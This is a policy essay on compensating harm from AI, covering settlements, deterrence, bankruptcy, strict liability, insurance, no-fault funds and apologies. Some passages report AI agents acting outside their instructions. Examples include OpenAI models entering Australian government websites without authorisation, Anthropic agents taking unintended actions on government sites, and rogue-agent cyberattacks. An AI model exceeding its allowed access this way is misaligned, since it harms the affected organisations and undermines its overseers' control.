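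Anthropic's copyright payments began in the week of 23 November 2026. The first instalment was $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the total (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*). Under the default split, an author with a publisher would receive about $1,100 of that.

#### Chatbots and self-harm

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI's companion chatbots. The defendants argued that US constitutional free speech protections barred her claims. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability, and ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had settled four other cases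 in New York, Colorado and Texas.

Garcia formally ended her case on 15 October 2026, and the court file does not show what she received. According to Moen, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of 25 October. It is therefore impossible to say how much these companies pay for a death, or how they divide the payment between financial loss and grief.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states and five sets of private claimants sued OpenAI in a single week of October 2026. Tech Justice Law, a legal organisation, brought three of the private suits, one of which concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

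### Group claims and the lawyers' share

A claim worth €7,800 may not justify €10,000 in legal costs, even if the loser has to repay some of them. If 1,000 rejected applicants with claims of that size sue together, the claims total €7.8 million. If the lawyers and a litigation funder (an investor who pays the costs in return for part of the proceeds) take 30%, each applicant still receives €5,460.

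Lawyers' share of settlements varies widely. They received 48% of the SafeRent money. In Michigan, fees and other costs made up about a third of the $20 million settlement over false fraud findings. The authors' lawyers planned to ask for 20%, then requested 12.5%, but the court allowed about 6.8%, or $101.56 million. It also withheld a tenth of that until the lawyers account for how the money reached authors. Small cases can require almost as much work as large ones, so a high percentage does not necessarily mean the lawyers overcharged. SafeRent's applicants might have received nothing without them.

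Litigation funders can take even more. In 2019, 555 British sub-postmasters settled with the Post Office for about £58 million after its faulty Horizon accounting software had made money appear to be missing. Legal and funding costs took about £46 million, leaving roughly £20,000 each for people, some of whom had lost their businesses and homes. Their lawsuit established that the software was unreliable, which later helped many of them clear their names. But when a public body caused the harm, it seems wrong for victims to spend most of their compensation proving it. Courts could avoid this by making the defendant pay the funder's fee on top of the damages.

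Group claims also have to reach the people they are meant to compensate. Rights holders claimed 91.3% of the books in the Anthropic settlement, compared with a typical rate of about 10% in class actions, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). In Michigan, 39% of eligible people filed a claim. The Anthropic claimants had unusual advantages, including a searchable list of books, contact details from more than 170 publishers and organisations that reminded them of the deadline. Rejected job applicants have no such organisation, and often only the employer and its vendor know who they are.

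The Product Liability Directive lets representatives sue on behalf of several injured people, but group claims work best when everyone has a similar loss. Copyright law provided one rate for every book, whereas 1,000 job applicants had different salaries and chances of being hired. A court could award each applicant a standard sum for discrimination and assess lost earnings separately, so that everyone would receive something without 1,000 full trials.

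### Secret settlements

The main argument for settling is that people get paid sooner and with more certainty. Garcia's case took two years even without a trial, and an appeal on the free speech question could have added several more. A defendant may also run out of money during a long case, and Character.AI filed for bankruptcy three days before Garcia ended hers. A grieving family may want privacy too, and a company may pay more for it.

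The harm from a confidential settlement falls mostly on people outside the case. If they never learn what a company knew about its product's dangers, parents cannot judge the risk and the next family has to gather the evidence again. That family's lawyers also cannot tell whether a settlement offer is low. Companies facing many similar cases have a particular reason to settle the first ones. TikTok and Snap both settled without disclosing the terms in January 2026, shortly before a trial over claims that social media had addicted and harmed children, according to Education Week's *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026).

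Class action settlements are more open than individual ones because a US judge has to approve the terms in public. The amounts SafeRent and Anthropic paid are therefore public, while the value of the Character.AI settlements is unknown. Individual settlements could keep the family's name and the amount private but leave the evidence about the product open. Florida has taken a similar approach since 1990, with a law that restricts court orders and agreements that conceal a public hazard. Companies would probably offer somewhat less if the evidence stayed open, but a family's need for money is a poor reason to keep a danger to other children secret.

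## Whether paying compensation makes companies prevent harm

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it. Economists reason that a company that must compensate victims in full should spend on prevention up to the value of the harm avoided. Whether this works in practice depends heavily on how many victims get paid and how much money the company has.

### When most victims never get paid

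Suppose a bank's credit model wrongly refuses some loans. Each wrong refusal costs the applicant $10,000, and the bank could prevent it with extra checks costing $4,000. If the bank always compensated applicants for this loss, it would pay for the checks because they cost less than the compensation.

If a wrong refusal does $10,000 of harm and the checks to prevent it cost $4,000, the bank could prevent the harm for less than it would cost to compensate. But if only one claim in four succeeds, the bank expects to pay just $2,500 per wrong refusal. It saves $1,500 each time by skipping the checks, so it lets the harm happen.

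| Share of victims who get paid | Expected payout per harm | Does a $4,000 check save the bank money? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | Yes |
| 50% | $5,000 | Yes |
| 40% | $4,000 | It breaks even |
| 25% | $2,500 | No |
| 5% | $500 | No |

People who never claim compensation also count as unpaid. Many applicants don't know that software rejected them, so for automated decisions the true share paid may be near the bottom of the table.

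The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell worked out a correction in *Punitive Damages* (1998). If a company causes harm H and has to pay damages D with probability p, it expects to pay p × D for each harm. For that to equal H, a court should set D at H ÷ p. In the bank's case, this is $10,000 ÷ 0.25, or $40,000 per successful claim.

Any award above $16,000 would make the bank buy the $4,000 checks. But a court rarely knows what prevention would have cost, and another worthwhile precaution might cost $9,000. At $40,000 per claim, the bank pays on average the full $10,000 for each harm, so it has reason to take any precaution that costs less than that. At $60,000, it would pay an average of $15,000, and might spend $12,000 to prevent a $10,000 harm or stop lending to whole groups of people.

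Of the $40,000, only $10,000 compensates the winning applicant's loss, and the other $30,000 is in effect punitive damages. The bank pays the right total for four harms, but one applicant receives all of it and the other three get nothing. The human rights courts that refuse punitive damages would not award the extra $30,000. American courts can award punitive damages, but the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If only 5% of the bank's victims were paid, the formula would require $200,000 per claim, and the punitive part would be 19 times the loss.

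The formula also fits poorly with what most people think punishment is for, because it depends on how likely the company was to escape paying, not on how badly it behaved. It requires almost no multiplier for an oil spill that nobody could hide, even if the captain was reckless, but a large one for a hard-to-detect fault in a credit model, even if everybody at the bank meant well. In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (2000), Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that people did not set higher punitive awards when the wrong was harder to detect, so juries are unlikely to apply the formula unprompted. A judge who wanted to apply it would have to estimate p only from the claims that reached court.

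Where possible, it is better to raise the share of victims who get paid. If all four applicants recover $10,000, the bank faces the same $40,000 bill and nobody gets a windfall. Notices that software made a decision, rights to an explanation and group claims all help raise that share, so they help with prevention as well as redress. Duties to report incidents do too, because an organisation cannot claim for a break-in it does not know about. After Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its AI agents had taken unintended actions on government websites, the White House ordered leading AI companies to reveal any such incidents and help the affected organisations repair the damage, according to Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*.

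If many victims will never come forward, a legislature could keep the multiplier but send the extra money elsewhere. Indiana, for example, pays three quarters of punitive damages into a state fund for victims of violent crime.

### When the company has too little money

The multiplier fails against a company that cannot pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a company whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause will take too little care, because it cannot lose more than it has.

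A company worth $0.5 billion might run an AI agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion disaster. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only $5 million, because it can't lose more than it is worth. A safeguard that removed the risk for $12 million a year would be well worth buying for society, but the company would spend more on it than it saved. Raising the damages to $8 billion wouldn't give the company any more reason to buy the safeguard, since it would still lose only $0.5 billion in a disaster.

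Amounts this large are plausible. Kahn cites Axios reporting that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have prepared for the political backlash from a large AI-caused incident, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet, power or water. Losses on that scale could exceed what even a very large company can pay. An unprofitable start-up already has little to lose.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

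Families had sued Character.AI over suicides and self-harm. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

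Character.AI acknowledged that its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. It spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, and by August it was losing $8–9 million a month (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Google had paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the company's technology, bought out shareholders and brought its founders back to Google. Creditors generally cannot collect from a company's former shareholders, so victims who claim later may recover little even if the company was valuable when the harm occurred.

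The first court papers did not cover how the company would treat the lawsuits. Under US bankruptcy law, injured people are usually ordinary unsecured creditors, with the same priority as suppliers. In the invented case below, a bankrupt chatbot company's assets sell for $45 million.

| Rank | Creditor | Owed | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lenders with a claim on particular assets | $15 million | $15 million |
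| 2 | Lawyers, bankers and other costs of the bankruptcy | $8 million | $8 million |
| 3 | Recent wages and taxes | $2 million | $2 million |
| 4 | Suppliers and other ordinary creditors | $40 million | $16 million |
| 4 | Families with injury claims | $10 million | $4 million |
| 5 | Shareholders | Whatever is left | Nothing |

The families get 40 cents on the dollar, and less if the lenders' share grows. They may get more if the company had liability insurance or if they can also sue a solvent company, as the families suing Character.AI did with Google. When a US company is liquidated, bankruptcy law requires ordinary claims to be paid before punitive damages and most fines. This protects compensation, but it also means a multiplier adds least to what the companies most likely to fail have to pay.

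Character.AI auctioned its assets in two parts, according to its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million, partly for a licence to its intellectual property. The company Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, brand and AI models. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court planned to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

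The contract Smirks and Pangs signed in November required a court order freeing the buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations with the chatbots, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Under such an order, a family harmed before the sale could claim only against what remained of the old company. Buyers pay more for a business without old liabilities, which leaves more money for all creditors, including the families. But the product then continues under an owner that never has to pay for the harm the product caused before the sale.

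The company's assets for sale included its users' chats. The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. opposed the sale of the chats (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). California's attorney general objected that the data covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and linked each chat to a user's profile. Some users had confided in chatbots posing as therapists, and some files included risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. In its privacy policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026)).

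Character.AI replied that the buyer would run the platform and was not a data broker, and that no under-18 accounts would transfer. This answers the objection about known minors, but not about children who gave a false age or adults who never agreed to the sale. The November contract allowed the chats to be transferred without new consent, and it included no commitments from the buyer on privacy or safety after the sale. Part of the compensation for people harmed by the chatbots may therefore depend on a sale that exposes other users' private conversations.

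### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence rule makes a company pay for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay even if it took reasonable care. According to Kahn, strict liability for AI companies gained a lot of support in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. Several senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, arguing that this would give those makers and users more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

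The two rules can produce the same level of care and still have different effects. Suppose an AI agent that manages people's accounts would cause 100 harms a year, each worth $10,000. Its maker can prevent 60 of them for $4,000 each, but the other 40 would cost $15,000 each to prevent. The product earns $300,000 a year before any of these costs, and every victim with a valid claim gets paid.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
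|---|---|---|
| Spending on prevention | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Compensation for the other 40 harms | $0 | $400,000 |
| Loss left with victims | $400,000 | $0 |
| Company's result | $60,000 profit | $340,000 loss |

The maker prevents the same 60 harms under either rule, because neither gives it a reason to spend $15,000 preventing a $10,000 harm. But under negligence it profits from a product that costs victims more than it earns the maker. Under strict liability it would have to raise the price, reduce the product's use or withdraw it. Strict liability also means that courts don't have to decide what reasonable care is for a technology that changes every few months, and that companies benefit from finding precautions no court would have thought to require.

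If a product helps people in ways its maker cannot charge for, strict liability could drive it off the market even if it does more good than harm. A free medical chatbot, for example, might save lives without earning its developer anything, but the developer could still owe damages for every serious mistake.

Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The worry about open models seems well founded. Someone who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, cannot withdraw them or see how others use them, and may earn nothing from the release. Unlimited liability for all later uses would probably end many such releases. A narrower rule could hold commercial deployers strictly liable and publishers liable only for negligence, such as releasing a model after tests showed that it readily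 helped people attack computer networks. But this rule would leave some victims of anonymous misuse with nobody to sue.

Strict liability might lead AI companies to enter their customers' markets. A developer that must pay for mistakes in, say, legal advice might prefer to offer the advice itself, where it can control the risk and keep all the revenue. This could make products safer but would concentrate power in a few companies. One large claim could also bankrupt a smaller firm, while a company like Google can treat claims as a predictable expense.

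Shavell showed that strict liability can lead a company that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes to take less care than it would under negligence. Suppose the $0.5 billion company could cut its yearly risk of disaster from 1% to 0.3% by buying a $4 million safeguard. Under strict liability, its expected loss would fall from $5 million to $1.5 million. That saves only $3.5 million, so it would not buy the safeguard. Under negligence, the safeguard would also protect it from paying if the disaster happened anyway, so its expected loss would fall from $5 million to nothing and it would buy the safeguard. This holds only if a court can later tell that the company took reasonable care, which is hard to establish for a new kind of AI system.

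The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports liability in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), but objects to people who use it as an argument against regulation. The figures above support his position for disasters, because a regulator can require the $12 million safeguard in advance, whether or not the company could afford the damages. For smaller, frequent harms, such as unauthorised payments by an AI agent, strict liability on commercial providers looks attractive, since even a small company can pay the damages and victims would not have to prove carelessness.

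### What liability has done in medicine

The Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion penalty against Facebook in 2019 is a popular example of deterrence failing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026) notes that the company's share price rose after the announcement and that the Commission later tried to reopen the case over new alleged violations. Character.AI is a possible counterexample, because it ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025 after families had sued. Neither example is strong evidence, since investors may have expected a larger penalty for Facebook, and Character.AI was also under pressure from regulators and politicians.

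The evidence on doctors and hospitals is better because American states changed their malpractice laws at different times. In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod used US birth records from 1989 to 2001 to compare births before and after these changes with births in states whose laws had not changed. Caesarean sections and complications of labour both increased where states capped damages for pain and other non-financial losses. The economic model predicts this if doctors take less care when mistakes cost them less.

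They also found that complications and caesareans fell after states limited the "deep pockets" rule, under which a victim can collect everything from whichever defendant has the most money. A likely reason is that hospitals had been paying for doctors' mistakes, and the reform made doctors pay more of the cost. With AI, letting a victim collect from any company in the supply chain protects her if one of them is insolvent, but it could weaken the developer's incentive to be careful if the employer that bought the tool usually pays. Letting the employer recover the developer's share would restore much of that incentive, unless their contract rules this out.

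Other studies differ on the size of the effect. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), compared five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005 with other states, and found that preventable harm to hospital patients gradually increased after the caps. But Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), found no decline in the quality of care after states capped damages. They found signs of improvement when the law began to require a higher standard of care.

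Liability can also make people spend more without measurably reducing harm. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but family members treated there can. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference and the closures of base hospitals, which moved patients into civilian care. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

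The medical evidence supports a moderate effect that depends on who pays and what the law requires of them. This evidence may understate what liability could do for AI, because a developer can correct one model for all its users, while a hospital has to change the habits of hundreds of doctors. But injured patients can usually tell whom to sue more easily than people harmed by AI can.

### Insurance

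Insurance provides money for victims when the company has too little. If the law required the $0.5 billion company to buy another $1.5 billion of cover, the company and its insurer could together pay the full $2 billion. At a 1% yearly risk, the cover would cost at least $15 million a year. The $4 million safeguard that cuts the risk to 0.3% would reduce the fair premium to $4.5 million, so the company would have good reason to buy the safeguard even under strict liability.

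This works only if the insurer can see the safeguard and lowers the premium for it. An insurer that charges careful and careless companies the same price removes much of the reason to be careful. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found this problem among drivers. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), they used data on American states from 1970 to 1998 and concluded that wider insurance coverage led to more road deaths. Car insurers can use decades of accident records to set prices, but AI insurers have few such records, and the systems they insure can change with every update.

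Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that would remove almost any claim involving AI from some policies covering directors and professional mistakes. One reason is that a fault in a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas a warehouse fire affects only one. Other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, have backed cover that the start-up Armilla began selling in 2025 for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected.

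An insurance exclusion might make a large company more careful, since it would bear its own losses. But a small employer with a faulty hiring tool might go uninsured, and a rejected applicant who won her case could then collect little. Compulsory insurance would prevent that for ordinary harms, although requiring cover that no insurer will sell would be unwise. For the largest disasters, governments could require companies to insure a fixed amount and share losses above it among themselves, as American nuclear operators have done for decades.

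### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays people for a defined kind of harm without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The US vaccine injury programme is a well-developed example. Congress created it in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine market, to keep them making vaccines while still compensating the few people whom vaccines seriously injure.

| Question | How Congress designed the programme |
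|---|---|
| Who pays in? | Manufacturers pay a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, which buyers largely bear through the price |
| Who decides? | A special master, a judicial officer of the US Court of Federal Claims, with the government as the opposing party |
| What must the claimant show? | For injuries on an official list that began within a set time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused them. For others the claimant must prove it |
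| What can the claimant receive? | Medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain, or $250,000 for a death |
| Who pays the lawyers? | The fund, even for an unsuccessful claim if it was reasonable and in good faith |
| What does the claimant give up? | She must use the programme before suing the manufacturer, and accepting an award ends her right to sue |

A claimant can reject the award and sue, but her options in court are narrow. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988, but Congress has never raised the $250,000 limits for inflation, and people whose injuries are not on the list can face years of argument over what caused them.

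The tax does not depend on how many injuries a manufacturer causes, so it gives little incentive to make vaccines safer. Congress could accept that because the Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence for each vaccine before anyone can sell it. No American regulator licenses AI models in this way, so replacing lawsuits with a fund would remove one source of pressure on developers without adding another.

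Evidence from road accidents partly supports this concern. Cohen and Dehejia found that road deaths increased when laws limited drivers' liability and relied on no-fault insurance instead. David Loughran's 2001 study for the research organisation RAND found no such effect on fatal accidents, so the risk is plausible but unproven.

A fund can preserve more of the incentive to prevent harm by charging each company for the harm its own systems cause. Suppose two developers split the cost of a $20 million fund equally, but one causes $18 million of the harm and the other $2 million. The worse developer could halve its harm with a fix that costs $6 million. This would cut the fund's total cost to $11 million and the developer's share from $10 million to $5.5 million. It would save only $4.5 million, so it would reject the fix. If each developer paid for its own harm, the worse one would save the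 full $9 million and buy the fix.

A list of AI injuries would also be hard to write. It could include unauthorised payments by AI agents and wrongly suspended accounts, since records would show what happened and the losses are fairly standard. Discrimination in hiring would not fit on the list, because identifying it requires comparing how the tool treated different applicants. Paying a fixed sum without that comparison could also leave the biased tool in use.

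Existing proposals differ on who should benefit. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that robots should carry compulsory insurance, with a fund for uninsured harm. The Product Liability Directive allows countries to set up funds for injured people when no company is liable or the liable one is insolvent. The Federation of American Scientists wants money from technology settlements to pay for digital education, independent research and enforcement. That could prevent some harm, but the money would not reach the people whose injuries led to the settlement. It would be fairer to pay them first and spend only what remains on prevention.

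A fund seems most useful as a backstop to liability. In Britain, motor insurers finance the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. An AI equivalent could collect a levy from commercial developers, with higher rates for those whose systems cause more harm, and pay victims with valid claims when the defendant is bankrupt or unknown. It could then take over the victim's claim and recover what it can from the company or its insurer. If a company like Character.AI went bankrupt, families with claims against it would not have to depend on what its assets sold for.

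## Apologies

A compensation fund can pay a bereaved family without anyone admitting that something went wrong. A mother whose child benefit HMRC stopped may find such an admission useful, since a letter clearing her name could help her with a landlord or lender. But an apology takes little effort to write, and an organisation can express regret without admitting fault.

### What turns a statement into redress

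Suppose HMRC wrote to a claimant: "We stopped your child benefit because we wrongly believed you had emigrated. We had dropped a check that would have caught the mistake, and that was our fault. You did nothing wrong. We have paid the missing months, will refund your late fees and have restored the check."

In this invented letter, HMRC acknowledges the facts, so the recipient no longer has to prove them, and accepts responsibility, which clears her of suspicion. It addresses her rather than the press and commits to redress she can check in her bank account. If HMRC had only expressed regret for any inconvenience to families, she would have nothing to show her landlord.

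*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve components of an apology, drawn from research on human apologies. People usually put nine of them into words, including "sorry", an explanation, an expression of regret and a request for forgiveness. The other three are behaviours: listening, showing concern and keeping the promises made. Keeping promises matters most for redress, because a promised refund doesn't compensate anyone until it is paid. Asking for forgiveness seems dispensable, since it means asking something of the person who was harmed.

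### Two company statements

In September 2026, OpenAI apologised because its AI agents had entered Australian government websites without permission, including a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Character.AI posted a statement on the social network X in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued it over her son's death. The table sets out the main clauses of both statements. OpenAI's are from *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

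| Company | Clause | What the company does with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "In June, during internal training and evaluation" | Dates the event and places it in its own work |
| OpenAI | "our models accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to" | Admits the central fact, with the models as the ones acting |
| OpenAI | "We also should have handled our response better" | Accepts fault for the response |
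| OpenAI | "We are sorry and working to do better in the future" | Apologises and makes a general promise |
| Character.AI | "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users" | Expresses grief without mentioning any cause |
| Character.AI | "our deepest condolences to the family" | Offers the family sympathy, as any outsider could |
| Character.AI | "we take the safety of our users very seriously" | Defends its own record |
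| Character.AI | "we are continuing to add new safety features" | Promises improvements without conceding that anything was missing |

OpenAI's statement passes the test, but only just on responsibility, because its clearest admission of fault concerns its response rather than the access itself. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) criticises the industry's tendency to blame models for operating within parameters that staff set. OpenAI explained that the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards on its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Somebody at OpenAI chose to run the model without those safeguards, and a stronger apology would have called that choice a mistake.

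Tilo (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* that OpenAI offered the affected agencies dedicated support, promised a taskforce with independent Australian experts and sent an executive to answer a parliamentary committee's questions. The executive, Jason Kwon, also apologised to the parliamentarians in person, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

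OpenAI found the problem in mid-August and told the first two agencies on 10 September. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, it notified them through a general email address and apologised publicly only after the prime minister had revealed the breach. An apology made after exposure is still worth having, but it gives people less evidence of whether the company would have owned up by itself.

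Character.AI expressed regret but accepted no responsibility. But it was facing a lawsuit over a death and disputed liability, and a company that sincerely believes it did not cause a harm should not confess to it. OpenAI had far less to lose. The comparison shows how differently companies can word a statement, not which company was sorrier. Still, Character.AI's post gave Garcia no information about what its chatbot had told her son or what the company had known.

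### Does accepting responsibility matter?

Jennifer Robbennolt, an American legal scholar and psychologist, tested the effect of apologies in an experiment published in 2003. She asked 145 university employees to imagine that a neighbour riding a bicycle had run into them, that their broken arm needed surgery, and that the neighbour had offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs. She randomly assigned them to versions of the story in which the neighbour gave no apology, a partial apology or a full apology. In the partial apology, the neighbour said she was sorry that they were hurt and hoped they would feel better soon. In the full apology, she added that the accident was all her fault because she had been going too fast and not looking.

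| Apology | Would accept the offer | Would reject it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Partial | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Full | 73% | 13–14% | 13–14% |

The injuries and the money offered were identical in every version. People who received the full apology were less angry than those who received the partial one (2.86 against 3.74 on a five-point scale) and thought the neighbour more likely to be careful in future. They also gave the offer a higher rating for making up for their injuries (3.55, against 2.52 among people who received no apology). A partial apology did no better than no apology on any of these ratings, and mostly left people unsure what to do.

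These percentages come from only about 20 people per row, and the difference in acceptance between a full apology and none was borderline statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 361 people, Robbennolt varied how badly the pedestrian was hurt and how clearly the cyclist was at fault. Apologies had no detectable effect on whether people would settle, but a full apology still improved their opinion of the cyclist. After a severe injury, a partial apology led people to hold the cyclist more responsible and think the offer less adequate than if she had said nothing, though it helped somewhat when the injury was minor or the fault unclear.

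The evidence that full apologies change people's feelings is stronger than the evidence that they settle cases. The second experiment also suggests that expressing regret without a full apology is riskiest after serious harm, which is when companies are most tempted to do it.

Settling more easily is not always good for the person who was hurt. In a later study of more than 550 people, apologies generally reduced how much money participants demanded, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau. A lower demand is fine if the apology repaired part of the injury, but a claimant with €7,800 in losses who accepts €4,000 because the employer's manager was gracious has settled for too little. An apology should therefore come with an offer that covers the measurable losses.

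### Late rides and $5 coupons

Robbennolt's participants imagined their injuries, whereas Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) studied customers with a real, though small, complaint. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* reports their 2017 experiment on about 1.5 million Uber riders in six large American markets. Riders entered the experiment after a trip that was among the 5% most delayed in the city, which usually meant arriving 10 to 15 minutes later than the app had predicted. Those who received no apology later spent 5–10% less with Uber than similar riders whose trips were on time.

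An hour after the late trip, Uber sent each rider one of seven emails or, in the control group, nothing. The emails contained a general apology, a promise to do better, an acceptance of fault or no apology, and some included a $5 coupon for a future trip. The researchers followed each rider's spending for 84 days. The figures below compare each group's spending, minus the value of any discounts, with the control group's.

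| Email | Spending over 7 days | Spending over 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| General apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Promise to do better | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Acceptance of fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Coupon without an apology | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Coupon and general apology | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Coupon and promise to do better | +0.8% | −0.6% |
| Coupon and acceptance of fault | +1.3% | +1.1% |

The margin of error is at least one percentage point, so many of the smaller figures could be due to chance. Overall, coupons brought riders back a little, but apologies without a coupon had no clear effect, even when Uber's email said "that's our fault". Adding an apology to a coupon had no measurable effect beyond that of the coupon.

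Some riders had second and third late trips, and the researchers sent only some of them another apology each time. A second apology with a coupon made no significant difference. A third apology reduced spending, compared with riders who also had three late trips but received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think that customers take an apology as a promise of better service, which each new failure breaks.

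They explain the value of the coupon with a model in which an apology is a signal. Suppose 50 careful firms and 50 careless ones have each let a customer down. If apologising is free, all 100 do it, and a customer who gets an apology still has a 50% chance of dealing with a careless firm. If apologising costs $5, a careless firm has less reason to pay, because the customer will probably discover that it is careless and leave anyway. If 40 careful firms and ten careless ones then apologise, a customer who gets an apology has an 80% chance of dealing with a careful firm.

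There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. Only about 30% of riders opened emails like these, so most of the riders counted as receiving an apology never read it. A mass email from a company's marketing department may also be the weakest form of apology. Finally, three of the four researchers had worked for Uber, although their contract meant the company did not review the paper before release.

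The studies by Robbennolt and by Halperin and colleagues tell us little about grave harm. A hypothetical broken arm and a ride that arrives 15 minutes late are far less serious than a bereavement or two years under suspicion of fraud. Spending is also a poor measure of repair for people who cannot take their business elsewhere. The mother has no other tax authority to claim from, so her continued dealings with HMRC would not show that she had forgiven it. The only evidence these studies offer on grave harm is Robbennolt's finding, no more than a hint, that partial apologies can backfire after severe injuries. To learn more, researchers would have to follow people harmed by real decisions and ask them months later what the apology was worth to them.

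### Why lawyers advise against apologising

In many legal systems, a claimant can use what the other side says, including in an apology, as evidence. If an employer writes to a rejected applicant that its hiring tool was biased, the letter can help her prove the bias. The same tool may have rejected 1,000 people, and an apology to one of them could become evidence for all of them. An insurer may also refuse to pay if the employer admitted fault without the insurer's permission.

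Apology-protection laws are meant to remove the fear that an apology will be used in court as evidence of fault. Massachusetts passed the first American one in 1986, and most states now have one, often limited to medical care. Under California's law, if a driver says "I'm sorry you were hurt, the accident was all my fault", a claimant can use the admission in court but not the expression of sympathy. Colorado's 2003 law for health care protects admissions of fault as well. British Columbia has protected full apologies in civil cases generally since 2006, and its law also stops insurers from cancelling cover because of an apology.

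If Robbennolt is right, California's version makes partial apologies safe, though they did nothing for her participants, and leaves the useful kind risky.

The lawyer Lee Taft objects to all such laws on moral grounds, and defended this view in *Apology Within a Dialectic* (2005), a reply to Robbennolt. He argues that admitting a wrong means accepting its consequences, so a legally protected apology leaves out the part that matters. The law professor Jonathan Cohen concedes that most people would prefer an apology that exposes the speaker to a legal claim, but thinks they would rather have a protected apology than none. Robbennolt's results favour Cohen's view. She told some participants that the cyclist's words could be used in court and others that they could not. Participants took this into account when judging the cyclist's motives, but rated a protected apology no less sincere or sufficient.

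Evidence conflicts on whether laws protecting apologies reduce litigation. *Does Sorry Work?* (2011), by Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu, compared American states before and after they protected doctors' apologies. It estimated that the laws increased the number of resolved malpractice cases by about 15%, apparently because cases settled faster, and that payments fell most for severe injuries. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), by Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi, used an insurer's records of claims against most of the doctors in one specialty. It found that the laws made little difference for doctors who performed surgery, but that those who did not became more likely to be sued, and the average payment rose.

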